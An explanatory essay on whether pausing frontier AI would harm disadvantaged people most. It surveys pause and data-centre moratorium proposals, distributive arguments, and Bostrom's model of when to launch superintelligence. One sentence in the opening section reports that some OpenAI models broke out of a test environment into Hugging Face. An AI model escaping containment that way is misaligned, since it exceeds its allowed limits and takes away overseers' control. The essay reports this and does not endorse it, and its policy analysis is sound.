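# Would pausing frontier AI harm disadvantaged people most? The distributive objections to AI moratoria

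## What a pause would stop, and who might lose by it

Frontier AI models are those at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Since 2023, researchers, company employees, campaigners and legislators have asked those companies to stop or slow down. Most fear that the companies will soon build systems nobody can control, and many also object to AI's effects on jobs, electricity bills and the concentration of wealth.

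Some opponents of a pause raise a distributive objection, meaning they think it would be wrong because of how it would divide gains and losses between people, whatever its total effect. They argue that poor, sick and disabled people would wait longer for tools they badly need, while companies and well-off customers kept using what they already had. Supporters of a slowdown reply that fast development harms these same people first. The two sides are often arguing about different things, because "pause" can refer to several different policies and "disadvantaged" to several different groups.

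### Five kinds of proposal

| Proposal | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Training of models more capable than those that exist | Use and sale of existing models |
| Slowdown | Nothing outright; capabilities improve at a lower rate | Training, release and use |
| Moratorium on development and sale | Training and sale of frontier models, in some versions their use as well | Weaker AI systems |
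| Halt to data-centre building | New construction and upgrades | Training and use in existing data centres |
| Keeping strong models internal | Public release of the strongest models | Training, and the company's own use |

(A "moratorium on state AI laws", like the ten-year ban that the US Senate struck from a bill in 2025, as K-12 Dive reported, is a different thing: it would have stopped states from regulating AI.)

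The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, proposed the best-known training pause in March 2023. Its open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. More than 1,000 business leaders and scientists signed, but the labs went on training. Had they complied, GPT-4's users could have kept using it, and the loss would have been a delay in more powerful systems. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have since drafted a similar international agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, but people would keep their access to current applications.

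The length of a pause matters too. The 2023 letter asked for six months. A later statement, whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

During 2026 several company leaders came out for a slowdown, which they call "pacing". AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that Anthropic called in early June for companies to slow or suspend development, and that in late July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said developers might have to slow down voluntarily. On 28 July employees of the leading labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development, should that become necessary. More than 1,200 had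 signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code.

Anthropic's chief executive joined in on 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He hopes to gain perhaps a year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers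 to learn much from them about the dangers. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, quickly agreed.

Amodei's November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), opposes a pause more sharply. It calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and proposes legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems build their own successors. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reads the worry about authoritarian states as being about a pause by America or Anthropic alone, and asks whether Amodei would favour one that bound everybody. The question also matters for the distributive debate, since a pause that some companies ignore leaves their customers ahead of other companies' customers.

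Slowdowns and pauses overlap. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. While a pacing rule is in force, it works much like a pause for models above that level.

The civil-society statement of 29 September 2026 goes a good deal further. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the number of signatories in its title, and the text is in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). The signatories, who work on digital, labour and environmental rights among other things, argue that the harms of AI have already arrived. They want governments to ban the development, financing and sale of frontier models, companies to cease deploying them, and investors to stop paying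 for them. They set five conditions for lifting the moratorium:

- independent certification of advanced models before release, including working means of containment and shutdown;
- disclosure of spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests;
- human rights and environmental due diligence, backed by civil and criminal liability;
- a prohibition on capabilities that nobody can reliably control;
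- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, health and finance among them.

This is the only one of the five proposals that could take away something people already use, because it covers "deployment". How much it would take away is unclear, since the signatories define frontier AI by its potential for "severe or widespread harm", without a capability threshold. Read broadly, that definition could include chatbots that hundreds of millions of people now use. A lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in San Francisco in November is narrower in this respect. The groups want the court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

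Musk's version of pacing would restrict public release instead of research. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). A government that could block releases could bring about the same result. This arrangement fits the distributive objection best of all those in the table, because only the owners of the strongest models would have them.

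### The data-centre bill and the states

The US proposal with the most legislative activity behind it would pause the construction of data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the bill on 25 March 2026. The press release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), describes it as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", but the text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* contains no limit on training. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, and the bill would slow progress in capabilities only later and indirectly, as companies ran short of computing power.

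The ban would apply to any site that companies use to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also apply to any site above 20 megawatts with either liquid cooling or equipment to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. Both new construction and upgrades would have to stop, including work already under way, until Congress had passed laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
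- workers share in the economic gains, through measures against job displacement and a sharing-out of the companies' wealth;
- new data centres do not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and do create union jobs;
- affected communities can approve or reject a data centre.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly, so it could not lapse by itself.

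A less noticed section of the bill would require the Commerce Department to forbid exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws. Few countries could meet that condition at first, and those with small legislatures and understaffed regulators would probably take longest. The bill's sponsors want to protect American households, but it could delay computing capacity in much poorer countries.

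Neither version of the bill has come to a vote. The Senate sent its version to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and no later action was listed as of August (LegiScan, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June with nine cosponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a national moratorium the same week (Broadband Breakfast, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Even so, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) found little support in Congress at the start of July.

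The bill to impose a moratorium on AI data centers drew opposition from both parties. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026), the Democratic senator John Fetterman refused to "help hand the lead in AI to China", and the industry's Data Center Coalition warned of slower critical services and higher costs for families. From the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues that a moratorium would probably worsen the concentration of wealth its supporters want to stop.

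Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress in the November 2026 midterms. On 17 November, a group of sitting and incoming House Democrats urged passage of the bill, according to *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (Times Republican, 2026). The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Other Democrats have different plans. *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) describes a package on electricity costs, water use and secrecy agreements that would not halt building.

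States and towns have moved faster. Sanders' office counted more than 100 local moratoriums by March, and on 14 July New York became the first state to impose one. According to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul's order holds up projects that need more than 50 megawatts, and legislators in fourteen states had by then introduced restrictions of some kind. The halt lasts up to a year while officials write rules to protect the environment and the grid, according to Associated Press' *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Earlier in the year, both chambers of Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

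Elsewhere, governors set conditions on data centres rather than imposing a halt. Massachusetts now requires the host community's backing for any new AI data centre (Villani, 2026, *Mass. Gov. Orders Community Deals For New AI Data Centers*). Virginia's governor announced rules on transparency, pollution and costs but declined to impose a moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom*). California enacted seven laws on electricity, water and disclosure (CBS News, *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*).

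### Who the disadvantaged are

"Marginalised" and "disadvantaged" describe people with less income, health, power or legal protection than others. At least four groups fit that description, and they have different reasons to want AI development to move quickly or slowly.

Many poor people in poor countries have no access to a doctor, lawyer or tutor. Even a mediocre AI tool may be better than what they have, so they have a strong interest in getting one, but a weaker interest in how fast frontier models improve. If an existing model would serve them nearly as well as next year's, then a phone, a data plan or support for their language would help them more than training another model.

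Minorities and low-paid workers in rich countries live nearer to the harms of AI development. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Barragán Wants the EPA to Publish Annual Data*, relays a California congresswoman's account of an AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, whose operator ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits for months near a neighbourhood already dealing with asthma. A Reuters analysis of an xAI project in the area found that estimated asthma rates were above the county-wide rate in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles of the turbines, though this does not show that the turbines made residents ill. These residents could benefit within the first week of a halt to data-centre construction, but would gain nothing if companies merely kept new models internal.

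How a pause would affect disabled people depends largely on whether they already rely on AI. A blind person who uses a model to describe photographs would keep it under a training pause but might lose it under a moratorium on deployment. Someone with an impairment that today's models do little to help with has more reason to care about the next generation of models.

Old and sick people have the least time to wait for new treatments. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and for a patient in that position, a delay of a few years is the difference between living and dying. A healthy thirty-year-old, even a poor one, may not need the same treatment before it arrives, even if it arrives late.

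One person can belong to several of these groups and have conflicting interests. The Sanders bill's findings cite a reported Amazon plan to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. A warehouse worker with failing kidneys has reason to want such automation slowed and medical research sped up, but most of the proposals above would affect both.

### Four meanings of "disproportionate"

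Even when the group and the type of pause are specified, the claim that the pause would hurt that group disproportionately can mean four things. The group may lose more than others in absolute terms, or more relative to what its members have. Its loss may count for more when losses to worse-off people receive extra weight. Or the pause may widen the gap between the group and everyone else.

Suppose a pause delays a medical tool. Without the pause, 800 poor people would each have 20 healthy years left, and 200 well-off people would each have 40. The pause takes one of those years from each poor person and three from each well-off person. The well-off lose more per person because they would have had the tool at once, while many of the poor would have had to wait for it even without the pause. Suppose also that a year lost by a poor person counts four times as much as a year lost by a well-off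 person.

| Meaning | Poor | Well-off | Does the pause hit the poor harder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute loss, whole group | 800 × 1 = 800 years | 200 × 3 = 600 years | Yes |
| Loss relative to what one has | 1 ÷ 20 = 5% | 3 ÷ 40 = 7.5% | No |
| Weighted loss, per person | 4 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 3 = 3 | Yes |
| Gap between the groups | 20 years left becomes 19 | 40 years left becomes 37 | No: the gap narrows from 20 years to 18 |

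The first answer is "yes" because there are four times as many poor people, so they lose more in total although each loses less. Anyone who argues that most of those who would die waiting are poor is using this total. Per person, the answer would be "no". With two groups, the per-person answer would always match the answer about the gap, because the gap changes by exactly the poor person's loss minus the well-off person's.

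The second "yes" depends on how much weight the poor person's year gets. Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is, supports some extra weight but does not specify how much. In this example, any weight below three changes the answer to "no".

The type of pause can matter more than the choice of measure. If the well-off kept most of their access, say through employers with private arrangements, each would lose only half a year. All four measures would then count against the pause. Disadvantaged people would lose 800 years in total and the well-off 100, the relative losses would be 5% and 1.25%, the weighted losses would be 4 and 0.5, and the gap would grow from 20 years to 20.5.

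The calculation should also include the harms a pause would prevent. If slower development spared each poor person pollution, fraud or unemployment equivalent to losing a year and a half of healthy life, that person would gain half a year overall, and the pause would pass by every measure.

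## The case that delay costs the worst-off most

Set out in steps, the distributive objection to a pause runs:

1. Advanced AI will bring large gains in health, schooling and income.
2. People without a doctor, tutor or lawyer have the fewest substitutes for what AI could give them.
3. A pause would delay the gains.
4. So each year of delay would cost these people more than it costs others.

In September 2026, the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny made nearly all of this argument, writing that slowing AI does enormous harm and that the poorest suffer a good part of it. Its example was an after-school programme in the Nigerian state of Edo, where pupils with an AI tutor reportedly learned in six weeks what takes others a year and a half or more. The newspaper also opposed letting companies race without rules, and recommended spending enough on safety for AI to advance as fast as possible.

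Other opponents of a pause complain more broadly about harm to patients or to everyone alive. In R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole replied to the 2023 pause letter. Cleveland Clinic researchers had told them about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and they warned that a pause "might mean delaying and foregoing these advances". They also hoped for cheaper energy but made no particular claim about the poor. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Townhall's *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* (2026) warned that holding back medical AI "could cause real patient harm" through missed insights and late diagnoses. In Colombia, El Espectador's *La paradoja de frenar la IA* observed that AI's harms make headlines, while nobody counts a drug discovered three years late among the harms of regulation.

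### Would the gains reach the poor?

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes the most detailed hopes for poor countries. He guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. Health campaigns have already eliminated smallpox, and he thinks AI could plan such campaigns and their logistics better than people do.

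He is more tentative about incomes. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Output per person in sub-Saharan Africa, about $2,000 a year when he wrote, would then reach roughly $12,400 after ten years. If a pause delayed the boom by a year, with ordinary growth of 4% in the meantime, output per person after the same ten years would be about $10,700. The difference is more than four-fifths of the region's output per person when he wrote, so anyone who believes in the dream scenario has good reason to worry about even a short delay.

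Amodei stresses that this will not happen by default. He is less confident that AI can reduce poverty than that it can invent things, because economies depend on people and institutions. Corruption could defeat good plans, governments might refuse AI's advice, and automation could close off the usual route to growth for countries that have not yet industrialised. He also worries that the people least able to make good decisions will opt out of the technology that could help them. He expects that those who are behind "won't fully catch up", at least in the first few years.

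Amodei wants companies to pace the frontier, so he does not use these hopes to argue against every kind of delay. But he opposes a full pause for three reasons, which are the "great benefits" of AI, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

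The claim that the worst-off have fewer substitutes for AI is easier to support. *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* (Björkegren, 2026) reports that Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 37 in the United States, and that 90% of Kenyans settle their disputes outside the formal justice system. For many people there, the alternative to a chatbot's advice would be no advice.

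The argument also assumes that enough of the worst-off would get access to AI tools, since people lose nothing from the delay of a tool that would never have reached them. Suppose a year's use of an AI medical adviser gives ten extra days of healthy life to someone without a doctor and two to someone with one. Suppose also that everyone with a doctor would get the tool, but only a tenth of those without one would. With a year's delay, people with doctors would lose two days each, and people without doctors would lose one day on average. People without doctors would lose more only if over a fifth of them would have had the tool that year.

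Some usage figures suggest that this condition often fails. According to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, internet users in high-income countries visited ChatGPT nearly 50 times as often as those in low-income countries in May 2025. At that ratio, a visit from a low-income country would have to be worth almost 50 times as much for the loss per internet user to be equal. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) finds from usage data that a small group of professionals generates nearly all the value from AI use within developing economies. Those professionals are probably also the most likely to have a doctor and a lawyer already. Improving readiness and access would help poor countries, but *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) projects that rich countries would still gain more growth from AI.

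None of this makes the loss to poor people small, and they may be much less able to bear it.

### A billion deaths

Matthew Barnett gives the largest number on this side of the debate in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026). He writes that a ten-year delay would mean that "nearly a billion people will die" of disease and ageing, people whom faster medical progress might have saved. Barnett wants AI development to go faster for the sake of the billions of people alive today. In practice this brings him close to a person-affecting view, on which what matters is how people fare who exist or will exist anyway. But he argues mostly from uncertainty. He thinks nobody can predict what a delay would do over billions of years, so its effects over the next few decades should decide whether to delay.

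The figure of 900 million lives is too high. About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, or about 62 million a year. At that rate, a ten-year delay could lead to at most about 620 million deaths, even if AI would have prevented every death from the first day, including those from accidents and violence. Deaths will rise as populations age, but to reach 900 million over the decade they would have to average 90 million a year, about 45% more than now. If AI would have prevented half of all deaths at the current rate, the delay would lead to about 310 million deaths, and if it would have prevented a tenth, 62 million.

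Barnett's broader judgement can still hold after the correction. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one. With eight billion people alive, cutting the risk by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. A ten-year delay would lose more lives than that if AI would have prevented more than about 13% of deaths during those years. This threshold is far below 145%, but still high for a technology that would have to pass through clinical trials and health systems first.

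By the same arithmetic, a fairly small reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a pause. Even if AI would otherwise have abolished death at once, at most 62 million people would die because of a year's delay, so the delay would be worth having if it lowered the risk by 0.8 percentage points. (This counts a death at ninety the same as a death at five.) The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a year of delay would reduce the risk. Barnett thinks it would do so very little, partly because he considers the risk very low to begin with. He points out that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through wide use, as people found faults and fixed them, and he expects the same of AI. Lifland thinks the risk is high enough to require many years of slowdown.

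People also disagree about how long a pause would last. The 2023 letter asked for six months, which on the most generous assumption about AI would mean 31 million lives lost, not a billion. However, wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would probably scare off investors and turn into an AI winter, a long period of low investment and slow progress in which only gradual improvements in computer chips would move AI forward. The post concludes that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". Someone who expects such a winter should count the harm over decades of delay rather than six months. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks AI development is unlikely to stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people would hardly forget about something so useful. Both are predictions about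 how investors and governments would behave, and there is little evidence for either.

Barnett's figure is a total for the world, so even a corrected version would not show that the worst-off lose most. If Amodei is right about how fast health benefits spread, about half of those benefits would still not have reached the poorest countries five to ten years after powerful AI arrived. Many people there would die in that period with or without a pause. A pause would cause extra deaths in those countries mainly later, when the delayed treatments would otherwise have arrived.

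### Is delaying a benefit a harm?

Suppose a woman with heart disease would have received a new drug in 2030, but a pause delays it to 2033 and she dies in 2031. Whether the pause harmed her depends on the baseline, meaning the situation we compare with what happened to her.

Compared with her life before the pause, she has lost nothing, since the policy left her with every treatment she already had. But she has lost years of life that she would have had without the pause. Her loss could also be measured against what she had a right to, though it is hard to see how she could have a right to a drug that nobody had invented.

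The best way to judge a pause is to compare the world with it to the world without it, because that comparison includes everything the pause changes. Opponents of a pause rely on this comparison when they say that delay kills, so they also have to count the harms that a pause would prevent. Bostrom makes a similar point from the other side. He argues that the choice is "between different risky trajectories", and that a world without advanced AI is not safe either, because people die in it every day.

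Even if the pause leaves the woman worse off, her complaint may be weak. Many philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Drowning a stranger, for example, is worse than failing to save one. On this view, people who pause AI merely decline to provide a benefit, and a duty to provide benefits is usually weaker than a duty not to injure.

That defence works for a company that slows its own research, but less well for a government that imposes a pause on everyone. A man who refuses to take out his own boat to rescue a swimmer has failed to help. If he chains up someone else's boat as its owner is about to launch it, he has done more than fail to help, because the swimmer would have lived if he had stayed at home. A ban on training new models is closer to chaining up the boat. A ban on using existing models would go further, since it would take away help that people already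 have.

So opponents are right that a compulsory pause can harm people by delaying a benefit, but that doesn't by itself make the pause wrong. If the boat's owner were about to run down other swimmers, chaining up the boat would prevent harm. Supporters of a pause see frontier AI in much this way. Governments already forbid companies to sell most new medicines before trials are complete because untested medicines can kill people, even though some patients die waiting.

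Barnett would put the burden of proof on the government. He argues that caution across a whole society is not a neutral default, because enforcing it takes coercion, and he prefers "a presumption of liberty". This presumption is a reasonable starting point, but it cannot settle the question, because people whom a dangerous system might hurt also have a claim to be left alone. Barnett himself would give up a year of progress for a large enough reduction in risk.

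The boat analogy also raises a problem for the distributive part of the objection. If a ban wrongs people, it does so by stopping a supplier who was on the way to them. AI companies mostly supply people who can pay, or whose employers can, so the customers who would have had the next model within weeks have the clearest complaint against a pause. Someone the technology would have reached ten years later, or never, has a weaker complaint of this kind, however great their need. They may have a stronger complaint against governments and companies for not supplying them with existing models.

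### Faster progress or wider supply?

Much of the evidence for the objection concerns AI that a training pause would leave in place. The Nigerian pupils used a tutor built on a model available in 2024, and Hospodářské noviny notes that today's basic subscriptions are incomparably better. Townhall counts 1,614 AI-enabled medical devices that US regulators had authorised by June 2026, and complains that critics lump such tools together with frontier models. The complaint is fair, but it also implies that a government could pause frontier training without affecting those devices.

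Björkegren's account of AI in poor countries centres on the difference between older and newer models. Models like those of 2024 are good at retrieving information, and small versions already support health, farming and school services over mobile phones. Frontier models can also plan and carry out long tasks, but for now they work best alongside skilled staff, good records and reliable electricity. Fewer than 10% of workers in low- and middle-income countries do skilled knowledge work, compared with 41% in rich ones, so he expects AI that assists such workers to favour rich countries. But he allows that AI able to do the whole job might help poorer countries more, because a shopkeeper with little schooling could ask it for a marketing plan.

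In a study with David Lagakos and Mitchell VanVuren, Björkegren also modelled how AI growth would affect the income gap between rich and poor countries. e15's *Nerovnost není chudoba* ("Inequality is not poverty"), a Czech column, reports that the gap grew by at least 40% in half of their scenarios. Subsidising computing power for poor countries did little good for its cost, and only a faster spread of knowledge, management methods and technology from abroad made much difference. Infobae's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2026) describes two obstacles that the economists identify: many countries lack the skills and institutions to use AI well, and rich countries may buy up most of the available AI services and so raise the price for everyone else.

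The economist Tyler Cowen objects that in the model, AI makes legal services in Africa much cheaper but doesn't raise farm productivity at all, although algorithms already improve rain forecasts and irrigation. e15 adds that a wider gap is not regrettable if AI still leaves poor people better off than they would have been without it. This is a good reply to people who would slow AI to keep countries more equal, but it doesn't show that poor countries need the frontier to move quickly. The column itself says they can wait while rich countries pay for development, then adopt cheap, finished models that run on ordinary phones. Those models depend partly on today's frontier development, however, so a long pause would eventually delay them too.

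Barnett gives a more direct reason for speed. He expects the great medical gains to come from general-purpose AI workers that can speed up the whole economy, though he thinks they are dangerous for the same reason. When a commenter suggested advancing medical AI while slowing general-purpose models, he answered that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's. He argued that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given the world MRI scanners, because they also required other industries, such as large-scale production of liquid helium.

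If Barnett is right, slowing the frontier would delay major cures, and wider access to existing models could not make up for that. But the argument that poor people lack substitutes for AI has much less force here. Rich people have doctors, tutors and lawyers that poor people lack, but nobody has a substitute for a cure that doesn't exist. Once the cure existed, the rich would have the advantage of getting it sooner. So the objection is most clearly about inequality where existing models could already do much of the work, but its strongest case for speed concerns discoveries that rich and poor are both waiting for.

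Diseases that mainly afflict poor countries are an important exception. Amodei writes that malaria is hard to eradicate because patients need treatment every time they catch it, and that a single-dose vaccine would be much easier for a weak health system to deliver. Scientists were already working on such vaccines when he wrote, and more capable AI might bring them sooner. If a pause delayed that work, families in malarial regions would lose a good deal, and better access to today's chatbots would do little to make up for it.

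## Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Nick Bostrom tries to compare mathematically the deaths that a delay would cause with the deaths it might prevent. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want it sooner than others. He compares building it to risky surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him if he does nothing, and he has to decide whether to wait for a better surgeon.

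Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, on which human extinction is bad because eight billion people would die, and the loss of all later generations doesn't make it worse. This is surprising, because much of his earlier work was about those later generations. He left an analysis that includes them for another time. He also draws no firm line between superintelligence and AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do roughly everything people can), because his argument doesn't depend on one.

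### Now or never

In the simplest version of the model, people can launch superintelligence today or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Someone who kept that risk for good would live another 1,400 years on average. If p is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

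(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%. If each year after the launch is also k times as good as a year now, the limit rises to 1 − 40/(1,400k), or 98.6% when life is twice as good.

These limits are so high because the model assumes that people would live for 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that the same arithmetic would favour killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the simple model is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It shows only what raises life expectancy and leaves out how the gains and losses fall on different people.

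### How long to wait

In reality, companies could hold back a launch while researchers make it safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed fraction g each year from a starting level p₀. After t years it is p₀e^(−rt), where r = −ln(1 − g). Meanwhile people die of ordinary causes at a rate m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, they would die at a rate m₁ = 1/1,400. A person's expected remaining years are then

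E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help and the best time to launch is now.

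If safety improves by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the expression in brackets is 5.37 × p₀. With a starting risk of 5%, the expression equals 0.27 and the best choice is to launch at once. With 20%, it equals 1.07 and the best delay is eight months. With 50%, it equals 2.68 and the best delay is 9.4 years. About a fifth of people would die of other causes during that delay, but the survivors would face a launch risk of 19% instead of 50%. Expected remaining life would rise from 700 years to about 910.

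Whatever the starting risk, the best plan at this rate of progress is to wait until the risk falls to about 19% and then launch. At that point, another year of safety work would cut the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year who would have survived an immediate launch.

The best delay is longest when safety improves slowly but steadily. If safety improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it doesn't improve at all, waiting is useless, and in this version of the model launching at once is best even at a 95% risk.

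Bostrom then makes three cumulative additions. First, he discounts future years by 3% a year, since many people care less about their distant future. Extra centuries then lose most of their value, so there is less reason to hurry. Second, he assumes life after the launch is twice as good as life now, which brings the best date forward. Third, he gives extra years less value the more years someone already has. The value of x years becomes x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. Under that formula, people would need about a 60% chance of success to risk their remaining life on doubling it, though in many cases they might well demand better odds.

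| Version of the model (safety improves by 10% a year) | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after launch | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

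All four versions overstate how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people alive today are fairly young, so their deaths are decades away, but the model spreads those deaths evenly over time. In the first version, using the actual rate of just under 0.8% lowers the highest risk at which it makes sense to launch from 19% to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay becomes roughly ten years instead of eight months. The correction matters less when people discount the future. In the third version, it changes the best delay from none to about two years.

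### Build quickly, release slowly

Bostrom's later models split the wait into the time before AGI exists and a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up sharply at the start of the pause, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. After that, progress would slow as they ran out of easy problems.

In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety improves by 5% a year until then. The rate then jumps to 70% a year for about four months and 25% for the next year, before dropping back to 5% and eventually 2%. The best pause is nine months if the risk starts at 20%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 50%. If developers could also choose when to build AGI, the best plan at a starting risk of 20% would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which is what Bostrom means by "swift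 to harbor, slow to berth".

The best length for the pause also depends on the death rate from other causes. In the same scenario with a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 2.2 years. If the death rate from other causes fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI existed, the best pause would be 7.4 years, or 22 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. If that death rate doubled instead, the best pause would be 1.3 years. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise is more likely than a sudden fall, because AI could help people make bioweapons or start wars, whereas new medicines need trials and take years to spread.

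He also models safety tests that developers run during the pause. In the five-year scenario, if nobody knows the starting risk, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. The best policy is then to wait until the tests look good, so nobody can fix the launch date in advance.

### Why the worst-off might want it sooner

Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. Someone with few years left may well die during a delay, and someone whose life is hard has less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds.

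He gives no figures for this, but we can calculate some from his formula. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The best delay is about four months for someone with ten years left and nearly 13 years for someone with 60 years left. If society counts the two equally, the delay that gives them the most years in total is 4.2 years. If it gives triple weight to the person with less time, as a prioritarian might, the best delay falls to 1.7 years.

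Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom argues that this doesn't make poor people better able to wait for superintelligence, because they can still expect to die sooner. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years higher in the richest countries than in the poorest. The age difference makes the gap in the average person's remaining years much smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

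Prioritarians also have to decide whether the old are worse off than the young. Bostrom discusses four ways to judge this:

- **By years remaining.** The old are worse off because they will die soon, so their interest in an early launch gets extra weight.
- **By years already lived.** The young are worse off, which favours a later launch. Bostrom rejects this measure. If a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 without a treatment, he sees no reason why the younger child should have the stronger claim to it.
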